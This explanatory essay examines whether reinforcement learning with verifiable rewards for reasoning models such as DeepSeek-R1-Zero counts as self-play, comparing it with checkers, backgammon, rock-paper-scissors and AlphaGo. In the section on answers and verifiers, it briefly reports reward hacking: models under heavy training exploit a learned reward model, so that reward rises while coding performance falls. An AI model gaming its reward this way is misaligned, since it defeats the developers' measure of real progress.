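# Whether reasoning training that uses human-produced data counts as self-play

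## How reasoning models are trained and where human data enters

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train it largely by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check marks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as self-play, the method by which Go and chess programs became strong by playing against themselves. They disagree because they look at different parts of the process. At this stage the model learns only from solutions it wrote itself, much as a game program learns from its own games. But people wrote most of the problems and supplied the means of checking the answers, and they also wrote the web pages and books from which the model had earlier learned mathematics. The label may fit if "self-play" describes the structure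 of the training loop, but not if it means learning without human data.

### From text prediction to trial and error

Training begins with pretraining. A developer gathers a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model has not been trained specifically to answer questions, but it can continue a text, and a solution is a plausible continuation of a text that opens with an algebra problem. The most relevant base model here is DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

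In the conventional sequence, supervised fine-tuning follows. Developers collect problems with worked solutions and train the model to reproduce them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, a proposal for models that write their own problems, state the objective compactly. Take a problem $x$, a worked solution $c^*$ and a final answer $y^*$ from a dataset $D$, and write $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. Fine-tuning minimises

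$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c^*,y^*)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(c^*,y^*\mid x).$$

This training is imitation because the loss is small when the model gives high probability to the exact solution in the dataset. The solutions can come from a human expert or a stronger model, and training on a stronger model's solutions is a form of distillation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) throws away $c^*$ and keeps the rest. The model writes its own solution, ending in an answer $y$, and a verifier compares that answer with the stored one. Training maximises the expected reward:

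$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D,\;\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(y,y^*)\,\big].$$

In the simplest case, $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Both sides of the self-play question can cite this formula, because the model generates the attempt $y$, whose distribution shifts as the model improves, while the pair $(x,y^*)$ comes from $D$, which stays fixed. In most systems, people supplied the data in $D$.

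*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training models after pretraining, introduced the name RLVR. Its RLVR dataset held 29,946 prompts: 7,473 word problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a short program could check. The instructions had no stored answers, so the term "verifier" has to include these programs as well as answer keys. At the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that RLVR had become the de facto new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

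### One update, with numbers

DeepSeek updates the model's parameters using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Any such method needs a baseline for the reward, since a correct answer is more informative on a hard problem than on an easy one. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, gets its baseline by training a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline.

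Suppose the model writes eight answers to one problem and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each answer then gets an advantage, its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx 1.73,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.58.$$

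The update raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrected gets the same credit as the correction.

Two brakes keep the update from running away. Write $\rho_i$ for the ratio between the new model's probability of answer $i$ and the old model's. For a group of $G$ answers, GRPO maximises the average over problems of

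$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a correct answer in the example contributes 1.73 at the start and at most $1.2\times1.73\approx2.08$. Raising its probability beyond 1.2 times the old value doesn't increase the objective further. For a wrong answer, there is no further gain from lowering its probability below 0.8 times the old value. The last term penalizes drifting from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

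The model learns only from problems it solves some of the time. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is no advantage to learn from. If only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage rises to about 2.65, so rare successes count for more. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied this kind of training to a range of base models, similarly found that training fails unless the difficulty of the problems matches what the base model can already reach by exploring.

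Blind guessing on a four-option question also gets two out of eight right on average, and the update from those eight guesses would be identical to the one above. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a language model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, whereas in Go every move is valid once the simulator is set up correctly. They argue that GRPO still favours sound reasoning if pretraining has already given the model some ability to distinguish sound steps from unsound ones. Their explanation of why RLVR works therefore depends on the human text used in pretraining.

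### What "zero" removed

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the standard example of RLVR applied directly to a base model. It is far from the strongest model of late 2026, but DeepSeek published its training recipe in unusual detail, and it was among the first prominent language models to be peer reviewed. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, in Nature) and its long supplement describe the recipe.

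The "zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero means that DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and began reinforcement learning directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo and colleagues did this because they hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explores, partly because written solutions tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that produced them. At each step, the trainer sampled 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for 512 answers in all, and training ran for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty for diverging from the reference restrained each stretch of training without tying the final model to the base.

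The model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students in which the average entrant scored about 38%. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" began to appear where it revisited its own work. Guo and colleagues interpret the growing length as a sign that the model learned to think more about problems. Length alone is weak evidence for that, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers progressively longer.

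Everything except the demonstrations stayed. The supplement lists the problems, and the last row of the table applies only to DeepSeek-R1, the later model.

| Domain | Problems | Origin | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exams and competitions, up to international olympiads | Match with a stored number, expression or equation |
| Code | 17,000, plus 8,000 bug fixes | Programming-contest questions; real issues from GitHub | Hidden test cases; unit tests |
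| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them chemistry | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles from the web; puzzles generated by programs | Match with a stored option or number |
| General (R1 only) | 66,000 | Writing, editing, factual questions, role-play | Two learned reward models |

The reasoning problems total 88,000, or 80,000 if the 17,000 already include the bug fixes. Neither total matches the training details. The run drew 32 problems at each of 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in all, and Guo and colleagues equate this with 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 distinct problems. One critic complains in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the disclosure of training data is opaque, which seems fair on this point. Still, by any of these counts, the model practised on many problems that came from exams, contests, websites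 and code repositories, apart from some of the logic puzzles.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one answer and followed instructions poorly. To fix these problems, DeepSeek reintroduced demonstrations when training DeepSeek-R1, but built them from R1-Zero's own outputs. The team sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using the human versions as examples, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning the base model on this small "cold start" set produced an intermediate model that scored 59.0% on AIME, and a round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning solutions that the improved model had generated and that had passed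 a check; the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks. The resulting model scored 78.1%, and a last round of reinforcement learning, which added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, raised the score to 79.8%.

With this extra training, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and did worse on a Chinese olympiad, with 78.8% against 88.1%. It improved much more on a test of following formatting instructions, where the score rose from 46.6% to 83.3%, and it was also much stronger in programming contests. These differences can't be attributed entirely to human demonstrations, because most of R1's worked solutions in mathematics and code came from models.

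### Five places where human input enters

Human input can enter a reasoning model's training through pretraining text, demonstrations, problems, answers and verifiers, and the design of the environment. A developer can reduce one of these without changing the others, so "trained without human data" is unclear unless the developer specifies the stage.

Pretraining text is by far the largest source of human data. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, although it acknowledges in the supplement that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The text also included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many worked solutions. R1-Zero was therefore trained on demonstrations, but as ordinary text to predict. According to the supplement, this training lets the base model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement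 learning to select from.

In DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters showed no meaningful gains on AIME under the same kind of training, which Guo and colleagues attribute to their size. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before the first reasoning models, did improve. After about 10,000 updates it reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the version that its makers had tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek used this older model to rule out the possibility that the gains depended on a base model that had absorbed the output of earlier reasoning models. The experiment does this reasonably well, but it doesn't rule out the influence of solutions that people wrote. It also suggests that the content of pretraining matters as well as size, though the runs may have differed in other ways.

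Demonstrations are worked solutions that a model learns to imitate in fine-tuning. R1-Zero had none at this stage. R1's cold-start demonstrations are hard to classify as human or model data because R1-Zero produced the solutions, while people contributed the style and checked them.

The problems determine what the model practises. Going by the average lengths in the supplement, the mathematics, science and logic problems total about 13 million tokens, roughly a millionth of the pretraining text. But people had to invent each olympiad question, and a good one takes a skilled person a long time to write. For generated puzzles, people instead write the program that produces them.

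Answers and verifiers supply the reward. R1-Zero's run graded about 5.3 million attempts, and each right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so the verdicts gave the model less than a megabyte of information about correctness. The quality of the grading matters a great deal. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model to grade reasoning problems, because models under heavy training find ways to exploit one. When the team trained a model with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. People are still involved when the checks are automated. For contest problems in R1's cold-start data, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test cases. The team then used correct submissions to discard invalid tests, and kept tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

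The remaining choices in designing the environment are what the model sees, what it may do, and how the parts of the reward combine. DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to reason first and then answer, with each part in its own tags, and gave it a separate reward for following that format. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the data because they were too hard to check automatically, so the only mathematics in the run was problems with short final answers. Some choices that seem minor have large effects. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the model's accuracy and the length of its answers jumped.

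## What self-play means in games

Whether R1-Zero's training counts as self-play depends on what the term means. Language-model researchers borrowed it from researchers who study games, who haven't settled its meaning either. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) complained that self-play had lacked a formal definition for over half a century and that people held conflicting ideas of it. Two early programs show what the term covered in practice. The relevant details are what each program played against and what its programmer had given it.

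### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel's checkers program judged a position by adding up weighted features, such as how freely each side could move. It learned by changing the weights and replacing weak features with others from a reserve list. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) first had the program learn while it played both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received a copy of Alpha's weights. Each loss gave Alpha a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it away from weights that weren't working.

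At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given its previous position with a new score from looking ahead, then adjusted its weights to shrink the difference. It didn't learn directly from winning. Beta moved between Alpha's turns, so it influenced both the positions Alpha faced and the corrections to Alpha's weights.

Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12, but it lost five of the last seven. Samuel identified several flaws, among them that Beta could adopt a worse set of weights after a lucky win. After repairs, Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in a new series, lost four and drew six. This result is hard to interpret because a programming error stopped Beta from copying Alpha for part of the series, so some of Alpha's wins came against an opponent that was not improving.

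Samuel had supplied the rules, a list of 38 possible features without their weights, and a "sense of direction", a fixed preference for having more pieces. Alpha also played against people. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* later reported better results from a new scoring technique and improved learning from book games, though the program still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

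TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, is closer to what most people now picture. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used a neural network that takes in a position and estimates the outcome of the game. One network chose the moves for both sides. Write $Y_t$ for its estimate after move $t$ and $w$ for its weights. After each move, training changed the weights by

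$$\Delta w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k .$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$ sets how far back the correction reaches into earlier estimates. The formula pulls each estimate towards the next one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, so information about who won enters at the last position and spreads to earlier positions over many games. The weights started out random, so the early play was random too. Early games could last several thousand moves, while games between people usually take 50 or 60.

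In the first experiments, the network received only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program of Tesauro's that had learned from recorded expert games and used features encoding expert concepts. From version 1.0 on, Tesauro kept the same learning method but added Neurogammon's features to TD-Gammon's input, and the program became much stronger. Version 2.1 finished a 40-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

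### One loop for many methods

Later researchers tried to write down what such programs have in common. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. They fit the known methods into a single loop over a population of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing moves:

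1. Pick a policy to train. It may start out random, as a copy of the latest policy, or as a pretrained model.
2. Look up its opponent sampling strategy, a list of probabilities for meeting each policy in the population.
3. Train it against opponents drawn from that list. Zhang and colleagues call this step the oracle. In small games it can compute the best possible reply, and in large ones reinforcement learning approximates it.
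4. Add the result to the population, measure how the policies perform, and use the measurements to set the sampling probabilities for the next round.

The simpler methods differ mostly in how they sample opponents. Let $\sigma_{ij}$ be the probability that policy $i$ trains against policy $j$. Vanilla self-play always uses the latest version, so $\sigma_{ij}=1$ for $j=i-1$ and 0 otherwise. Fictitious self-play samples evenly from all earlier versions, so $\sigma_{ij}=1/(i-1)$ for every $j<i$. Prioritised variants give more weight to old opponents that the current policy still fails to beat.

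The loop does not depend on whether people supplied data. Zhang and colleagues explicitly allow a policy to begin as a pretrained model, and they cite AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from human games before it played itself. Hernandez and colleagues are stricter about opponents, requiring each one to be a copy of the learner or to descend from it, at least indirectly. Their framework does not specify where the learner's first weights came from, although they informally describe the agent as learning "purely" by playing against itself and policies generated during training.

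Both groups trace the simplest form of self-play, in which a program plays against the latest version of itself, to Samuel. That description fits his abandoned first attempts better than his Alpha and Beta arrangement, in which the opponent, Beta, stayed fixed during a game and changed only when Alpha had played well enough against it.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) uses the term much more loosely. It starts from the ordinary reinforcement-learning loop, in which an agent acts and an environment responds, and gets self-play by putting the same agent in the environment's place. By extension, it calls even minimax search "a kind of self-play", because a chess program looking ahead uses one algorithm to choose both sides' moves. But a program can search this way without learning anything, so a definition of self-play as a way of learning has to exclude minimax search.

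### What the opponent contributes

Researchers use the term "self-play" even more loosely outside games. In *Beyond Games*, Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023) reviewed 129 articles that applied neural Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead search guided by a neural network, to problems other than games. Many claimed to use self-play, often for problems with only one player. The reviewers found no accepted definition for checking these claims, so they asked how the opponent helps the learner in a real two-player game and found two ways.

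Kemmerling and colleagues reserve "self-play" for multi-player training in which the opponent generates both the states and the reward. When Alpha plays Beta at checkers, Beta's move produces the position that Alpha must deal with next. Beta also generates the reward, since whether Alpha's way of playing wins depends on the opponent.

Single-player training can have the reward property alone. Suppose a program plans delivery routes and earns +1 for a shorter route than its best earlier policy found, −1 for a longer one and 0 for a tie. Its reward depends on its past performance, and the standard rises as it improves. But the earlier policy doesn't change the map, the parcels or the effect of each turn. Kemmerling and colleagues call this self-competition, a term they take from Mandhane and colleagues.

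Ranked reward, a version of self-competition that compares a result with the agent's own recent scores, has outperformed training on the plain score. Kemmerling and colleagues could not tell whether the simpler versions have the same benefit. Self-competition changes the value assigned to a program's solutions but gives the program no new problems, whereas a Go program that plays itself gets both a changing standard and positions it has never seen.

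The reviewers suspected that some authors used "self-play" to mean even less. Some seemed to mean that they compared each new policy with the best saved one and kept the winner. This is a sensible precaution, but the policy doesn't learn from the comparison unless it affects the reward. Others apparently meant that a tree search improved on the network's first choice and the network then trained on the improved choice. Well-known Go programs use both practices alongside self-play, which probably explains the confusion. After excluding these cases, Kemmerling and colleagues could confidently attribute self-play to just one of the articles.

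### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let $A$ be a table of player 1's winnings, with a row for each of player 1's strategies and a column for each of player 2's. The players may randomise, with probabilities $x$ over the rows and $y$ over the columns. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_x\min_y\; x^{\top}Ay\;=\;\min_y\max_x\; x^{\top}Ay\;=\;v .$$

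The left side is the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee when the opponent knows $x$ and replies as well as possible. The middle is the lowest average payoff that player 2 can hold player 1 to when player 1 knows player 2's probabilities and replies as well as possible. By the theorem, these are equal, so neither player loses anything by revealing their probabilities in advance. Strategies that achieve the two guarantees form a minimax equilibrium. The theorem requires exactly two players, strictly opposed payoffs, a finite number of strategies and the freedom to randomise. If the game is also symmetric, $v=0$, because each player can guarantee whatever the other can.

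This guarantee matters for self-play because it covers opponents the learner has never met. In a symmetric game, a program that reached equilibrium by playing only itself could not lose on average to a human champion, even if its training included no human moves. It might not win by much, since an equilibrium strategy protects against strong opponents but isn't designed to exploit weak ones.

The protection disappears when the players' interests overlap. Suppose two drivers must each choose a side of the road, and they do well only if they choose the same side. A learner that practises with copies of itself may settle on the left and never crash in practice, then crash when it meets a driver from a country where people keep right. More self-play wouldn't help, because it can't teach the learner which side other drivers choose. The protection can also fail when there are more than two players,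 since two of three players can sometimes combine against the third, whatever the third does.

Even in the favourable case, the theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium exists, not that self-play will reach it. The difficulty of reaching it appears even in rock-paper-scissors.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average score is $p-s$ against an opponent who always plays rock, $s-r$ against paper and $r-p$ against scissors. These three numbers add up to zero, so the lowest can't be above zero. It equals zero only when all three do, which requires $r=p=s=\tfrac13$. Playing each move a third of the time is therefore the only strategy that nobody can beat on average.

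Suppose vanilla self-play trains a rock-paper-scissors player, and each new version is a perfect reply to the latest one. Version 1 plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors, and version 4 plays rock again. Each new version wins 100% of its games against the previous one, but version 1,000 plays exactly like version 1. From version 3 on, each version also loses every game to the version two places before it.

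In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, the learner replies to the whole history instead. If the past contains $R$ rocks, $P$ papers and $S$ scissors, rock would have scored $S-P$, paper $R-S$ and scissors $P-R$. The learner plays whichever scores highest. Suppose it opens with rock and, when two moves tie, picks the one it didn't just play.

| Round | Past rock, paper, scissors | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Move chosen |
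|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Scissors |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Scissors |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | Rock |
| 8 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Rock |
| 9 | 3, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Rock |
| 10 | 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | Paper |

From here on the moves come in runs of three. After 15 rounds the counts are 4, 5 and 6. After 303 rounds they are 100, 101 and 102, or 33.0%, 33.3% and 33.7%. If the learner keeps its current move at a tie, the runs grow longer and the shares still approach one third each, but much more slowly. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Lloyd Shapley later found a two-player game outside that class, in which the players' interests are partly shared and the averages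 circle indefinitely.

The learner is still cycling, though. At round 303, as at round 3, it plays one definite move, and anyone who worked out the pattern would beat it every time. Only the average over its history is safe, so someone who wants the safe strategy has to play that average, for example by choosing at random among old versions, instead of deploying the latest one.

A third method, the double oracle algorithm, solves the game outright. Zhang and colleagues work through the algorithm, which keeps a growing list of strategies and computes the equilibrium among those found so far. If the list starts with only rock, the best reply is paper, and the equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper. The best reply to that is scissors, and the equilibrium among all three is to play each one a third of the time. The algorithm must work out how every strategy on the list fares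 against every other and keep finding best replies, which is infeasible to do exactly in a game like Go.

Learning programs can get caught in the cycle even though they take small steps instead of jumping to a perfect reply. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with neural networks on a ten-round version of the game in which each player remembers the last three rounds. For each training method, they saved 100 versions of the learner and played them all against each other. Under vanilla self-play, the learner kept beating its most recent predecessors but switched between wins and losses against older ones. With opponents drawn from the full history, most versions beat most of those before them. With opponents drawn only from the newer half of the history, the learner lost to versions just outside that half. The results come from one training run per method, which the team describes as representative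 of many.

A player that beats its past self may not have improved. It has improved if the game is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Real games have both transitive and non-transitive elements, and a win rate against the previous version can't show how much of each is present.

Self-play can also fail without any cycle. Tesauro points out that a program playing itself at a game without chance may see only a narrow set of positions and develop a terrible strategy that looks consistent within that set. Researchers had found such failures in checkers and Go. Tesauro credits backgammon's dice with forcing TD-Gammon into varied positions, and suggests adding randomness to games that lack it. He judged TD-Gammon by its play against other programs and human experts, which would have exposed such a strategy.

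### When one role sets tasks for the other

The two players can have different jobs. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained an agent with two policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice moves the agent around and then stops. In one variant, Bob must return the environment to its starting state. In the other, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped. Alice sets each task by carrying it out, so every task in the second variant is possible.

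Let $t_A$ be the number of steps Alice takes and $t_B$ the number Bob takes. The rewards are

$$R_B=-\gamma\,t_B,\qquad R_A=\gamma\max(0,\;t_B-t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the time that Alice left over. Take the settings from one of the maze experiments, a limit of 80 steps and $\gamma=0.1$. If Alice uses 5 steps and Bob needs 12, Alice earns 0.7 and Bob −1.2. If Bob fails at that task, $t_B$ is 75 and Alice earns 7. If Alice spends 30 steps on a task and Bob fails, Alice earns only 2. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, and has to find a new one once Bob has learned it.

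This game isn't zero-sum, because whenever Bob takes at least as long as Alice, their rewards add up to $-\gamma t_A$, which depends on Alice's effort. Von Neumann's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues give a separate argument. At equilibrium, where neither policy can gain by changing alone, Alice's reward must be zero. If Alice earned a reward on a task, Bob would be taking longer than Alice had shown to be necessary, and Bob could improve. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never set, Alice could earn a reward by setting it and taking the fastest route, which contradicts the equilibrium. So Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. The proof assumes a finite set of states, deterministic moves, a separate table entry for every situation, starting points that cover every state, and an environment that either resets or is perfectly reversible.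 It doesn't establish whether training reaches the equilibrium.

In practice, the method helped Bob learn other tasks later. On a hill-climbing problem with a rare reward, plain reinforcement learning failed, while training with Alice did about as well as the best exploration methods of the time. In a corridor with 25 positions, Bob made less progress when Alice moved at random instead of learning. The random Alice gave him some useful practice early on but never set a long journey. The comparisons favor the method because they count only practice on the final task, not practice with Alice. Results also depended on how closely practice with Alice matched practice on the final task. Changing how often a maze began in the dark was enough to make one variant work well and the other poorly.

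Sukhbaatar and colleagues call Alice and Bob two versions of the same agent, but when the two are neural networks, they have separate weights and share only a design. Hernandez and colleagues require every opponent to descend from the learner, so Alice would not qualify. Kemmerling and colleagues also exclude asymmetric games in which two networks learn different jobs. Proposer and solver training of language models divides the work in the same way, but often uses one model for both roles, so it resembles self-play more closely than Alice and Bob do.

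### A structural test

These uses suggest a test with three conditions. Training is self-play if:

1. it includes another role, and behaviour in that role changes the situations the learner meets;
2. behaviour in that role also changes the reward the learner can get;
3. the learner, or a version of it, fills that role, so that the role changes as the learner does.

The table applies them to the cases above and to a chess program Tesauro mentions, which Sebastian Thrun trained against the existing program Gnuchess.

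| Training | Other role changes situations | Other role changes reward | Version of the learner fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's Alpha against Beta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TD-Gammon, with or without expert features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob with Alice | Yes | Yes, through the difficulty of the task | Same design, separate weights |
| Route planner against its own best score | No | Yes | Yes |
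| Thrun's chess learner against Gnuchess | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neurogammon on recorded expert games | No other role | No other role | No other role |

The third condition is easy to apply when the roles share weights or when one is an old copy of the other. It is harder to apply to Alice and Bob, which are separate networks. If separate networks can count, it is unclear where to stop. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compare Alice to the generator in a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Few people would call that self-play. One reasonable test is whether the two policies could swap jobs. Alice and Bob could, because they control the same body through networks of the same form, but an image generator can't do the work of a detector. This test is a judgement, since the published definitions don't settle borderline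 cases.

The more serious objection is that none of the conditions mentions human data. Much of the interest in self-play came from the prospect of learning without a teacher. Tesauro found it liberating that TD-Gammon had no human prejudices about backgammon, and Hernandez and colleagues justify self-play by pointing to new games for which no expert knowledge exists. Someone who hears that a system learned by self-play may well assume that people contributed little to it. If the definition permits any amount of human data, a developer can benefit from that assumption even when it is false.

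That is a good reason to state the human input alongside the label, but a weaker reason to define self-play as excluding it, because the characteristic behaviour of self-play comes from the training loop. Opponents that improve with the learner, cycles, and strategies that work only against oneself can all appear whether the first policy was random or learned from experts. Researchers routinely speak of AlphaGo's self-play stage even though an earlier stage used human games. The clearest example is TD-Gammon, which kept playing both sides of every game after Tesauro added features encoding expert knowledge to its input. If self-play required the absence of human knowledge, the version with those features, 1.0, would not count as self-play, even though its opponent and learning method were unchanged.

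## Learning without human data in games, and what it leaves in place

The structural test for self-play does not depend on where a learner's first knowledge came from. Training is human-data-free if it uses no examples produced by people, and a system can have this property without using self-play, or the reverse. DeepMind's program for Atari video games learned from the screen and the score instead of copying human players, but this wasn't self-play because the program played alone. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did use self-play, but only after learning from human games.

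### AlphaGo started from human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A position has roughly 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which narrows the search with neural networks trained in stages.

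The first network learned to imitate human players. It took in a position and gave every legal move a probability, and training raised the probability of the move a person had played. The positions, about 30 million, came from 160,000 games between strong players on the KGS Go server. On positions held back from training, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best system from any other group.

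The second network began as an exact copy of the first and learned from playing. In each game, the current version faced an opponent picked at random from a pool of its earlier versions, and it joined the pool itself every 500 rounds. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and the update made the moves of a won game more likely and those of a lost game less likely. Silver and colleagues already called this self-play. They used a pool, as fictitious self-play does, to keep the network from becoming too specialized against its latest opponent. After about 1.28 million games, the second network beat the first more than 80% of the time. Without look-ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, compared with 11% for an earlier network that had only imitated people.

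This second stage used no human games directly, but the network's starting weights came from training on 160,000 of them. "Trained without human data" would therefore accurately describe only that stage, not the whole program.

A third network learned to predict the winner from a position, and human games were a poor source of training data for it. Successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Self-play, unlike the human archive, could supply as many independent games as the team wanted, so they had the second network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

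Human play still influenced AlphaGo's moves in its matches. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead, using a network to select which moves to examine. The imitation network worked better for this than the stronger second network. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

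### What AlphaGo Zero removed and kept

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and used no human games. It also dropped the hand-designed descriptions of the board, and the fast simulated playouts that AlphaGo had used to help evaluate positions. A single network replaced AlphaGo's separate ones. It takes a position and returns move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win.

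Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. A simulation follows moves that have led to good results so far, with a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value updates the averages for every move on the path. The share of visits each move receives becomes a second list of probabilities, $\pi$, from which the program picks its move. At the end of the game the rules determine the winner, $z=\pm1$, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

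$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search looks ahead and makes 60% of its visits there, the update pushes the 10% towards 60%, and the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaGo Zero's target for each position was the result of its own search, whereas AlphaGo's first stage had used an expert's move.

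Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they kept. The program had the rules, which it used to generate legal moves and simulate their consequences, and its input had the shape of the board. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position, or swapping the colours, leaves the game essentially unchanged. It scored games with the Tromp-Taylor rule, which people don't normally use. Human players stop when both consider the game over and then agree on who owns what, as Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang*. A program that plays itself millions of times needs a rule that settles every final position mechanically. The team also kept tree search and a network design that it had adapted from image recognition.

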